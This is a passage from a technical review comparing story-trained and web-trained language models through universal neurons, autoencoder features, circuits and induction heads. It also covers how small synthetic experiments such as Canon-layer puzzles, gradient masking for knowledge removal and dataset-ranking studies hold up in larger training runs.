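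SimpleStories models also hold information about whole stories. Finke and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature from a model's internal vectors. For all but the smallest model, these classifiers did much better than GPT-4o-mini did from the text, but they had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. A more informative result is that accuracy in the larger models was about 30% lower near the first layers, which suggests that later layers make the information easier to read.

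### How much web-trained models share with one another

Before attributing a difference between two models to their training text, a researcher needs to know how much models trained on the same text differ. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, gives this baseline. Gurnee and colleagues compared such models because they assumed that a new seed is the smallest possible change, which would make agreement between seeds a rough upper limit on agreement after larger changes.

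They compared five GPT-2 models that differed in seed, using 100 million tokens from the Pile. In a GPT-2 medium model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. The figures for this and other comparisons are:

| What the researchers compared | What differed | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 small | Model seed | 4.2% |
| Neurons in GPT-2 medium | Model seed | 1.3% |
| Neurons in Pythia-160M | Model seed | 1.3% |
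| Autoencoder features for one layer of Llama 3 8B | Autoencoder seed only | 30% |

If a story-trained and a web-trained model of about this size shared only 1% of their neurons, that would hardly be evidence that the training text caused the difference. The baseline also varies between models, so it has to come from models with the same architecture as the two being compared.

The few universal neurons usually have a clear interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a particular first letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to a position in the text. They also found one that responds to medical writing and one that lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A story-trained model could easily have the first three kinds, since stories also have letters, commas and positions, but it would have little use for the last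 two. Some neurons with a common role in GPT-2 switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token, and others make the model's prediction more or less certain. These roles don't depend on the subject of the text, so they would be good candidates to look for in story-trained models.

A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next stage examined. Removing them significantly raised the loss, so they are not just an accident of the matching method.

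#### When the tool causes the mismatch

The bottom row of the table is a different kind of baseline, because the language model stayed the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' random seed. Because 70% of the features differed, many differences between two language models' features could come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

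Korznikov and colleagues could check features more directly in the sparse story-trained model, because its true units were known. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer and compared its features with the layer's actual neurons. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest feature was only 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.71. The transcoder scored higher in every variant they tried. Researchers might hope that this ranking also holds for web-trained models, but those models have no known units to check it against.

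The features that do match are the more important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each autoencoder feature was to reappear with a different seed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The stable features carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings. Groups of unstable features still covered the same few directions in each autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided those directions differently.

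Whole models also look more alike than their parts do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how attention heads respond to different kinds of token and reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the overall layout across four seeds of a small model. The details differed between seeds, and the study did not investigate why.

### Comparisons across model sizes

Lan and colleagues compared how features are arranged relative to one another, so two models could match even if their individual features pointed in different directions. They ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. They measured whether the features in one model were related to each other in similar ways to their counterparts in the other. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they should also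 be close together in the other.

Lan and colleagues mainly compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, two generations of Gemma at 2 billion parameters, Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion, and two versions of Llama 3 at 8 billion. They report high similarity between the models' middle layers, compared with a baseline of randomly paired features. They first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or markers, and pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common. This raised the scores, so the result applies to the features that were easiest to match. Each comparison was within one family of web-trained models, so the study is better evidence about the effect of model size than about the effect of training text.

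*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a narrower study, found a similar pattern. Attention heads that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word appeared at similar points in the training of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, although the second model is about 30 times larger.

#### Induction circuits from 124 million to 1 billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, searched six web-trained models for the heads responsible for induction. Each test sequence contained random tokens, with a pair A B somewhere in the middle and A again at the end, and the model had to predict B. For five of the models, Xu measured how much attention each head paid to B and removed the heads that attended to it strongly. For the 124M model, Xu instead removed the six heads whose output had varied most between test sequences during training. Three of these turned out to be induction heads, and the other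 three attended to the previous token. In most cases, Xu also removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Training text | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | FineWeb | 6 of 144 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | The Pile | 2 of 144 | 4.7% | 0.05% | – |
| Pythia-410M | The Pile | 11 of 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
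| Pythia-1B | The Pile | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo-1B | DCLM | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | DCLM | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

(DCLM is another web collection. OLMoE uses only part of its network for each token.)

A small group of heads was necessary for induction in every model, and larger models didn't consistently need more of them. The evidence is convincing for the 124M model, where removing any one of the three induction heads in the set lowered the score by 5 to 10 points, while removing any one of the other three lowered it by at most 1. The evidence from the billion-parameter models is weaker because they rarely succeeded even before any heads were removed. On 2,000 test sequences, removing the chosen heads reduced OLMo-1B's correct answers from 20 to 1, while removing random heads raised them to 44. In OLMoE, removing random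 heads had almost three-quarters of the effect of removing the chosen ones.

Xu also found evidence of similar circuits. In each of the three largest models, removing the heads that attend to the previous token reduced induction to between 0% and 0.3%, as one would expect if induction heads depend on them.

The further claim that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the model's size, is less secure. For the three smaller models, Xu took the top 20.8% of heads in each and counted how many had a recognisable role. Between 81% and 93% did, so the result was bound to be close to 20%. A different method gave about 18% for two Pythia models but 4.7% for OLMo-1B and 27.3% for OLMoE.

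In one experiment, Xu took the 124M model trained on FineWeb and continued training it on OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the threshold for induction before and after the switch. This is a mild test, because both corpora consist of English web pages and the second phase was short. Repeating the experiment with TinyStories as the second corpus would show which circuits survive a much larger change.

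### Shared circuits need a comparison with other tasks

A story-trained and a web-trained model might not share a circuit for an ability even if both lose it when the same kinds of component are removed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied two properties that a claim that they share one would need. A circuit is *consistent* if the same components recur across examples of one task, and *specific* if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

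Li and Subramani tested five web-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, school science questions and completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with individual neurons.

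| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. For example, removing the addition circuit hurt other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits did. Neuron circuits were task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A second attribution method showed the same contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and MLP blocks and 26.8 points for neurons. Autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

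Specificity is likely low because many components are useful for almost every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text.

Overlap between the circuits of a story-trained and a web-trained model is informative only when compared with a control. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 for circuits of two *different* tasks in the same model, which means that two equally large circuits would share about 72% of their components. Suppose a researcher found that the pronoun circuits of a story-trained and a web-trained model both relied on the early MLP blocks and some heads in the middle layers. The circuits for pronouns and for addition in a single model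 might overlap just as much. The researcher would have to show that the two pronoun circuits resemble each other more than they resemble circuits for unrelated tasks.

Two examples of the same task in the same model share few neurons, so low neuron overlap between two models is almost no evidence about the effect of their training text. Different attribution methods can also give different circuits for identical models. When Li and Subramani applied both methods to the same task and model, the overlap between the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks was only 0.23.

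The stage of training may also affect the comparison. In OLMo-2-1B, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were most consistent during the first 32 billion tokens and became less consistent later. The Sparse Transformer models trained on 4.9 billion tokens, including repeats. If other models change in the same way, story-trained models may have unusually consistent circuits because their training ends early.

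### The closest comparison of story and web circuits

Xu also searched for a circuit in story-trained models, using much the same method to rank the heads as in the 124M model. This comes closest to a direct comparison, but the task was different. Xu considered the 51-million-parameter model too small for the induction test and inserted another task into its training text. A passage gave a codeword after the words "the secret code is", and the model had to repeat it after some other text. Xu trained the model six times with different seeds, and every version learned the task.

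To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how many independent directions each head's output took across 2,000 examples. A head that produces the same output every time scores about 1. In one version, the scores of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to about 22 while the model learned the task. These four heads attended to the codeword 42 to 95 times as much as to an average token elsewhere. When Xu removed them, accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads had no effect.

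In the other five versions, the method picked out heads in the last three of the eight layers. This suggests that even a circuit's location can vary between story-trained models that differ only in seed, so a difference in location between a story-trained and a web-trained model wouldn't show that the training text caused it.

It is less clear how separate the circuits are. Xu summarizes the experiment as showing that removing one version's heads from another has no effect. But in the one table that tests this in both directions, removing the first version's four heads from a second version lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, slightly more than removing the heads identified for that version. Xu concludes that the two versions share these heads. However, heads with the same number in different seeds need not correspond, because swapping two heads within a layer leaves the model's output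 unchanged. Xu also tried no other first-layer heads in the second version, so the result may only mean that its first layer matters.

Xu compares the four first-layer heads to induction heads, since both attend to earlier tokens and copy them. But the usual induction circuit needs two layers, and a first-layer head receives only the tokens and their positions. Such a head could still find the codeword by learning to attend to any word on the fixed list of 512 that all the codewords came from. That would be a shortcut specific to the inserted task. The story-trained and web-trained models would then share a general ability to retrieve earlier words but use different circuits to do it.

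A like-for-like test would train one architecture on stories and on web pages, with several seeds for each, and then check whether models trained on different text match less well than models trained on the same text. TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 use the same tokenizer, so researchers could run a rough version without new training by applying Gurnee and colleagues' method to the two models, once on stories and once on web text.

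## Small synthetic experiments checked in larger training runs

Researchers can test a result from small synthetic training by training larger models on real text. This is more direct than comparing existing story-trained and web-trained models, which nobody trained for that purpose. Apart from the early-training formulas that researchers checked on Pythia, there are few examples. The two most useful concern a new kind of layer and a method for removing knowledge from a model. In both, what worked better in the small experiment mostly worked better in the larger one, but the size of the improvement in the small experiment did not reliably predict its size in the larger one.

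### What Canon layers compute

Attention is an indirect way to get information from a neighboring token. An induction head, for example, relies on a head in an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it, such as "oxy" with "R" in "Roxy". Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) proposed Canon layers to do this marking directly.

A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

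h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model learns the weights w and uses the same ones at every position. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1.0 for "oxy" and 0.8 for "R", and its weights are 0.5 for the previous token and zero for the rest. The new value at "oxy" is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, so the vector for "oxy" now contains information about "R".

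In a simple task of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128. With Canon layers or a second ordinary layer, a width of 16 was enough. Canon layers can go before the attention, inside it, before the MLP and inside the MLP. All four together add less than 0.2% to the parameters of a model with a billion or more. Several alternatives to attention already include a short weighted sum of this kind, but Allen-Zhu added them in more places and tested them systematically.

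### The puzzles behind the predictions

Allen-Zhu used five artificial tasks as tests, each meant to isolate one ability, and trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters from scratch on one task at a time.

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of Canon layers on a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links stated in the text | Chains 2 to 4 times as long |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly | About 30% larger networks of items |
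| Capo | Memorise invented biographies, seeing each 100 times | 10–15% more information per parameter |
| Mano | Work out nested arithmetic modulo 23 | About 30% longer expressions |
| Lano | Write sequences that obey an artificial grammar | Grammars roughly twice as hard |

A very short Depo problem might list the links A to D, D to B and B to C in scrambled order. The model then has to name the item two links on from A, which is B, without writing down the intermediate step. In a Mano problem, the model might have to compute (5 × 7) + (3 − 9) modulo 23, again in one step. The sum is 29, so the answer is 6.

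The differences on these tasks can be very large. After training on chains of up to eight links, an ordinary transformer was almost never right at four links, while one with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight. Saving one attention layer can't explain this gap, because Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the gain, and in some cases the models learned one-link questions equally fast with and without them. Allen-Zhu proposes that models can learn deep tasks only in stages, one link after another, and that Canon layers speed up each stage. He expects that, given unlimited training, an ordinary transformer could catch up. If he is right, larger models with Canon layers should learn more from the same amount of text than those without.

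Allen-Zhu also compared transformers with three *linear models*. These replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Gated linear attention (GLA) has the simplest update, which fades the old memory and adds the new token. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first looks up what the memory already holds, then writes only a correction. Mamba2 uses a different, more elaborate rule.

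When every model had Canon layers, transformers followed chains two to four times as long as linear models could, while linear models stored about 40% more facts per parameter. Allen-Zhu concluded that GLA with Canon layers achieves most of what the more complicated linear models do. The puzzle results don't fully support the later prediction that it would match GDN and beat Mamba2. GLA beat Mamba2 on Brevo but was behind both Mamba2 and GDN on Mano, so the overall ranking depends on how much weight each puzzle gets.

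### Are small web-text runs too noisy?

Academic researchers often compare model designs by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Allen-Zhu argues that such runs are too noisy to rank most designs. When he trained the same design with different random seeds, scores changed by up to 4 points on one benchmark, by 1 to 3 points on most others, and by up to 9 points on a test of extracting information from documents. Adding Canon layers to an ordinary transformer generally improved scores by less than these differences between seeds.

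Models of this size also lack some of the abilities that distinguish the designs. One of Allen-Zhu's tests gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. All the models scored between 30% and 36%, about the 33% expected from guessing. When two designs both score at chance, the test can't show whether one has more potential than the other.

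The noise is a good reason to distrust a single run, but averaging over repeated runs would reduce it. Suppose the average benchmark score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With eight runs of each design, the standard error of the difference is √(2/8) = 0.5 points, so a gain of 1 point would be detectable. By Allen-Zhu's compute figures, those 16 runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for one run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. More runs wouldn't help with the birth-year puzzle, though, because averaging can't reveal an ability that the models haven't learned.

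### The runs with up to 8 billion parameters

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) checked the predictions by training 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on a trillion tokens, except for some of the smallest transformers, which trained on two trillion. The text came from Nemotron-CC, a filtered web collection that a language model has partly rewritten.

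The table shows average accuracy on 13 standard benchmarks without and with Canon layers, after training on a trillion tokens. For each benchmark, Allen-Zhu took the best score from two or three learning rates. The linear models "without" Canon layers still have the short weighted sum that is standard in their designs.

| | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
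| GLA | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

#### Transformers

The main prediction held. Canon layers improved the transformer at every size, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Including the runs on two trillion tokens, the version with Canon layers scored higher in all eight pairs of transformers that differed only in the Canon recipe. If the recipe made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256 for independent pairs, but pairs of the same size share a random seed, so they aren't fully independent.

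The size of the gain is harder to compare. Models with Canon layers handled chains two to four times as long in the puzzles and scored about one point higher on an average of general benchmarks, a figure that couldn't have been calculated from the puzzle results. Learning speed is a closer comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, the 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to reach the final score of the one without them. The reduction was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion, so there was no sign that it shrinks as models get larger.

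The layers themselves may not account for all of this gain, because the recipe also applies rotary position encoding, the usual way to tell a transformer how far apart tokens are, to only a quarter of each attention head. Allen-Zhu chose this combination because it worked best in the puzzles. The training text had also changed since the runs on 100 billion tokens, and he says he can't tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the benefit visible.

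#### Linear models

With Canon layers, GLA and GDN were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, as predicted, and GLA beat Mamba2 by 0.6 to 1.6 points. On MMLU alone, however, GDN stayed ahead of GLA by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion. Allen-Zhu had also modified the designs, changing part of GLA and GDN, and halving the depth of Mamba2 and adding MLPs to it so that the models would have equal resources.

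Another prediction was that GLA would benefit most from Canon layers, followed by GDN and then Mamba2. Allen-Zhu reports that this order held at every size. It did for training loss, but not for the benchmark average. At 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points, the same as GLA and more than GDN's 0.5. GLA's benefit shrank as the models grew, from 2.8 points to 1.2 and then 0.4, so it may be negligible in much larger models.

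Part 4.1's claim that adding Canon layers to linear models never hurts clearly failed as a prediction. In the Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding them lowered the final MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1, and the score stayed 2 to 3 points below that of the same model without them throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression.

#### Finding and combining facts

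As predicted, the linear models were worse than the transformers at retrieving information, and the gap was much larger than any difference in the table. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one person's birth year. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, both of the largest transformers stayed above 97%, while the best linear model of that size fell to 68%.

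Allen-Zhu doesn't count the prediction that transformers can follow longer chains as confirmed. On the birth-year puzzle with one intermediate step, nearly all the models were close to guessing. Without unrelated text, the largest transformers reached about 50%, and the linear models did not. This difference fits the prediction, but most of it disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

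He concludes that small puzzles are better than large training runs at telling designs apart, because the large runs miss differences that the puzzles reveal. The results for Canon layers support this to some extent, since a benefit that wasn't visible after 100 billion tokens became visible after a trillion. But the conclusion is risky as a general rule, because no large run could count against the puzzles if a difference that appears is treated as confirmation and one that doesn't is blamed on the run not being sensitive enough. The Mamba2 result is valuable partly because it does count against the puzzles.

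### How independent was the test?

Allen-Zhu designed the puzzles, made the predictions, ran the larger experiments and chose which predictions to list. He published the training recipes, results and training curves for all 64 models, along with the weights of the 16 transformers, so others can check much of the work. But repeating the largest runs would cost another group around $100,000 each.

It is also unclear whether every prediction came before its test. Allen-Zhu added the puzzle results for GDN after a conference had accepted an earlier version of Part 4.1, and the current version already cites the large-scale result for GLA and GDN. But the first version of the transformer results appeared in May 2025, nearly three months before he released the large transformers. According to Allen-Zhu, other developers have since added similar short sums to two much larger open models. This suggests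 that they find the sums useful, but it doesn't test the rankings from the puzzles.

The puzzles are also narrower than children's stories. A Depo text consists entirely of links and questions about them, so even a small model gets enough practice to show what its design can do. In TinyStories, few sentences require following a chain of facts, so a design that helps with chains might make a large difference in the puzzles and no measurable difference on stories. Stories may be better for ranking designs by how well they learn ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which the puzzles mostly lack. The success of Canon layers is good evidence that small synthetic experiments can identify useful designs, but weak evidence that experiments with story-trained models would have identified this one.

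### Selective gradient masking

Research on removing dangerous knowledge provides a better test of findings from story-trained models. Developers can filter a subject out of the training text, but classifiers miss some documents, and a model may learn from the ones that remain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses selective gradient masking, a method meant to confine the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights, which are then deleted. It improves on the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which also used TinyStories and included stories about trees in the material to forget.

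Shilov and colleagues reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- *Text labelled as unwanted* changes only the reserved weights.
- *Text labelled as safe* passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to do without them.
- *Unlabelled text* trains the whole model in the usual way.

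At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The method should still work when some documents on the unwanted subject are left unlabelled, if those documents mainly change the weights that already deal with that subject. Measurements on a story-trained model showed that these documents did.

#### From Spanish stories to biology articles

The first experiment aimed to train a 64-million-parameter model on TinyStories in English and in a Spanish translation by Claude 3 Haiku, then remove its knowledge of Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, masking removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the other 99% did, as measured by a higher loss on Spanish at any given loss on English. Masking also did better than the earlier gradient routing method.

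Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Biology is harder to remove than Spanish because it overlaps with medicine and chemistry, while Spanish has many words of its own. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and had the errors typical of such labels.

Masking kept its advantage. At any given loss on general topics, it produced a higher loss on biology than filtering out the biology articles did. It even outperformed a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The removal was fairly durable too. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model that had unlearned biology after training, by a standard method called RMU, needed only 13 million.

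Masking slowed learning by different amounts in the two experiments. On stories, the masked model's final loss on English was about what the model trained with the 99% filter had reached after 80% of its training. On Wikipedia, masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6% compared with no filtering. The baselines differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but an estimate of the slowdown based on the stories would probably have been too high for Wikipedia.

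#### The trend with size

The story experiment also suggested that masking works better in larger models. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues defined *leakage*. In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067.

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Across story-trained models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage was consistently lower in larger models. In the largest, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

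This trend would matter a lot if it continued, since frontier models are thousands of times larger. But the Wikipedia experiment used only one size of model, so it couldn't test the trend. Leakage would also be hard to measure there, because nobody knows how many tokens about biology the classifier missed. In the story experiments, the larger models also trained on more text, and their reserved weights made up a smaller share of the total. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, not direct evidence about models with billions of parameters.

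### Choosing datasets with small web-text runs

Both of these cases changed the text and the size of the model together. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) changed only the size, which shows how reliable small experiments are when the text stays the same. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, mostly different selections and mixtures of web text. They then checked how often the better of two datasets for a small model was also the better one for a model with 1 billion parameters.

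Results from the models with 150 million parameters gave the correct choice for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. A run at this size takes about 2% (0.15²) of the computation of a run with 1 billion parameters, because every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which makes computation proportional to the square of the model's size.

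Reliability varied greatly between tests. Very small models could already rank the datasets by their eventual scores on ARC-Easy, a school science test, but on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, almost nothing short of the full-size run ranked them better than guessing. Part of the problem is that accuracy is a coarse measure. If a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% after training on one dataset and 20% after training on another, but always gives some wrong answer 40%, its accuracy is zero in both cases, even though it learned more from the second dataset. When Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked datasets by the probability small models gave the right answer, about 80% of the resulting choices between datasets were correct, even on two programming tests that were much too hard for those models. The change didn't help with two mathematics tests.

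The 80% figure is probably too high for story-trained models. Magnusson and colleagues' small models picked the wrong dataset in a fifth of pairs when only the model size changed, and a researcher who uses TinyStories to choose a design for a web-trained model changes the text as well. The figure is only a rough guide, though, because it comes from choosing between datasets rather than designs. The study's largest models were also small by current standards, and all its main tests were multiple-choice.

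### Why a ranking can survive, and when it reverses

A ranking can stay the same at a larger scale because a change that affects all the alternatives equally doesn't alter their order. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, going from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters raised the benchmark average by 9.2 points for the ordinary transformer and 8.8 points for the version with Canon layers. Because these increases were nearly equal, the Canon version kept its lead.

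This is probably also why forecasting the scores didn't help Magnusson and colleagues. They tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the scores of several small models and extending it to 1 billion parameters. For the same computation, none of the eight was more accurate for choosing datasets than ranking them at one small size. A forecast can account for models trained on one dataset improving faster with size than models trained on another, but errors in the fitted curves can cancel this benefit.

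Rankings are least reliable when the alternatives are close. Suppose two datasets truly differ by 2 points, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the variation follows a bell curve, one run on each dataset gives the right order about 92% of the time. With a true difference of half a point, this falls to 64%. Magnusson and colleagues found that the tests that ranked datasets well had either little variation between runs or large differences between datasets.

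This helps reconcile their results with Allen-Zhu's complaint about noise, even though their largest models were about as big as the ones he considers uninformative. Changing the dataset tends to affect scores more than changing the model's design. Allen-Zhu cites runs by Nvidia in which Nemotron-CC scored 3 points above one well-known web dataset and 7 above another, while Canon layers added about 1 point. A training run that is too noisy to compare layers may therefore still be precise enough to compare datasets.

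A ranking can also reverse because one alternative improves faster. Suppose the losses on two datasets fall with the amount of computation C as

loss X = 2.0 + 1.0 × C^−0.25, loss Y = 1.8 + 1.4 × C^−0.25.

At C = 1, X has the lower loss, 3.0 against 3.2. They are equal at C = 16, and at C = 10,000 Y has the lower loss, 1.94 against 2.10. A small experiment at a single size can't detect this reversal, however many times someone repeats it. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such curves cross but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

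Allen-Zhu's results include a likely example. Without Canon layers, GLA was the worst of the four designs at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.8 points behind the transformer and 1.2 behind Mamba2. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, it was ahead of both. Someone choosing among these designs based on the smallest models would have rejected GLA first. The differences are small enough that noise could partly explain the change in ranking.

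The settings of the small runs can also cause errors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs that compared how small and larger models ranked datasets. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. At much lower learning rates, it was above 0.92 for all three small models. Standard learning rates probably suit some datasets better than others, so the small model's ranking partly reflects how well each dataset fits the chosen rate. Story experiments that train every design with the same settings could misrank the designs for the same reason.

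Which design is best depends on what the larger model is used for. At 8 billion parameters, GDN with Canon layers beat the best transformer by half a point on the benchmark average, but every linear model was far worse at finding a birth year in 2,000 tokens of text. Both strengths had already appeared in the puzzles, where linear models stored more facts and transformers were better at retrieving information from the text. Giving each design a single score would have hidden one of these strengths.
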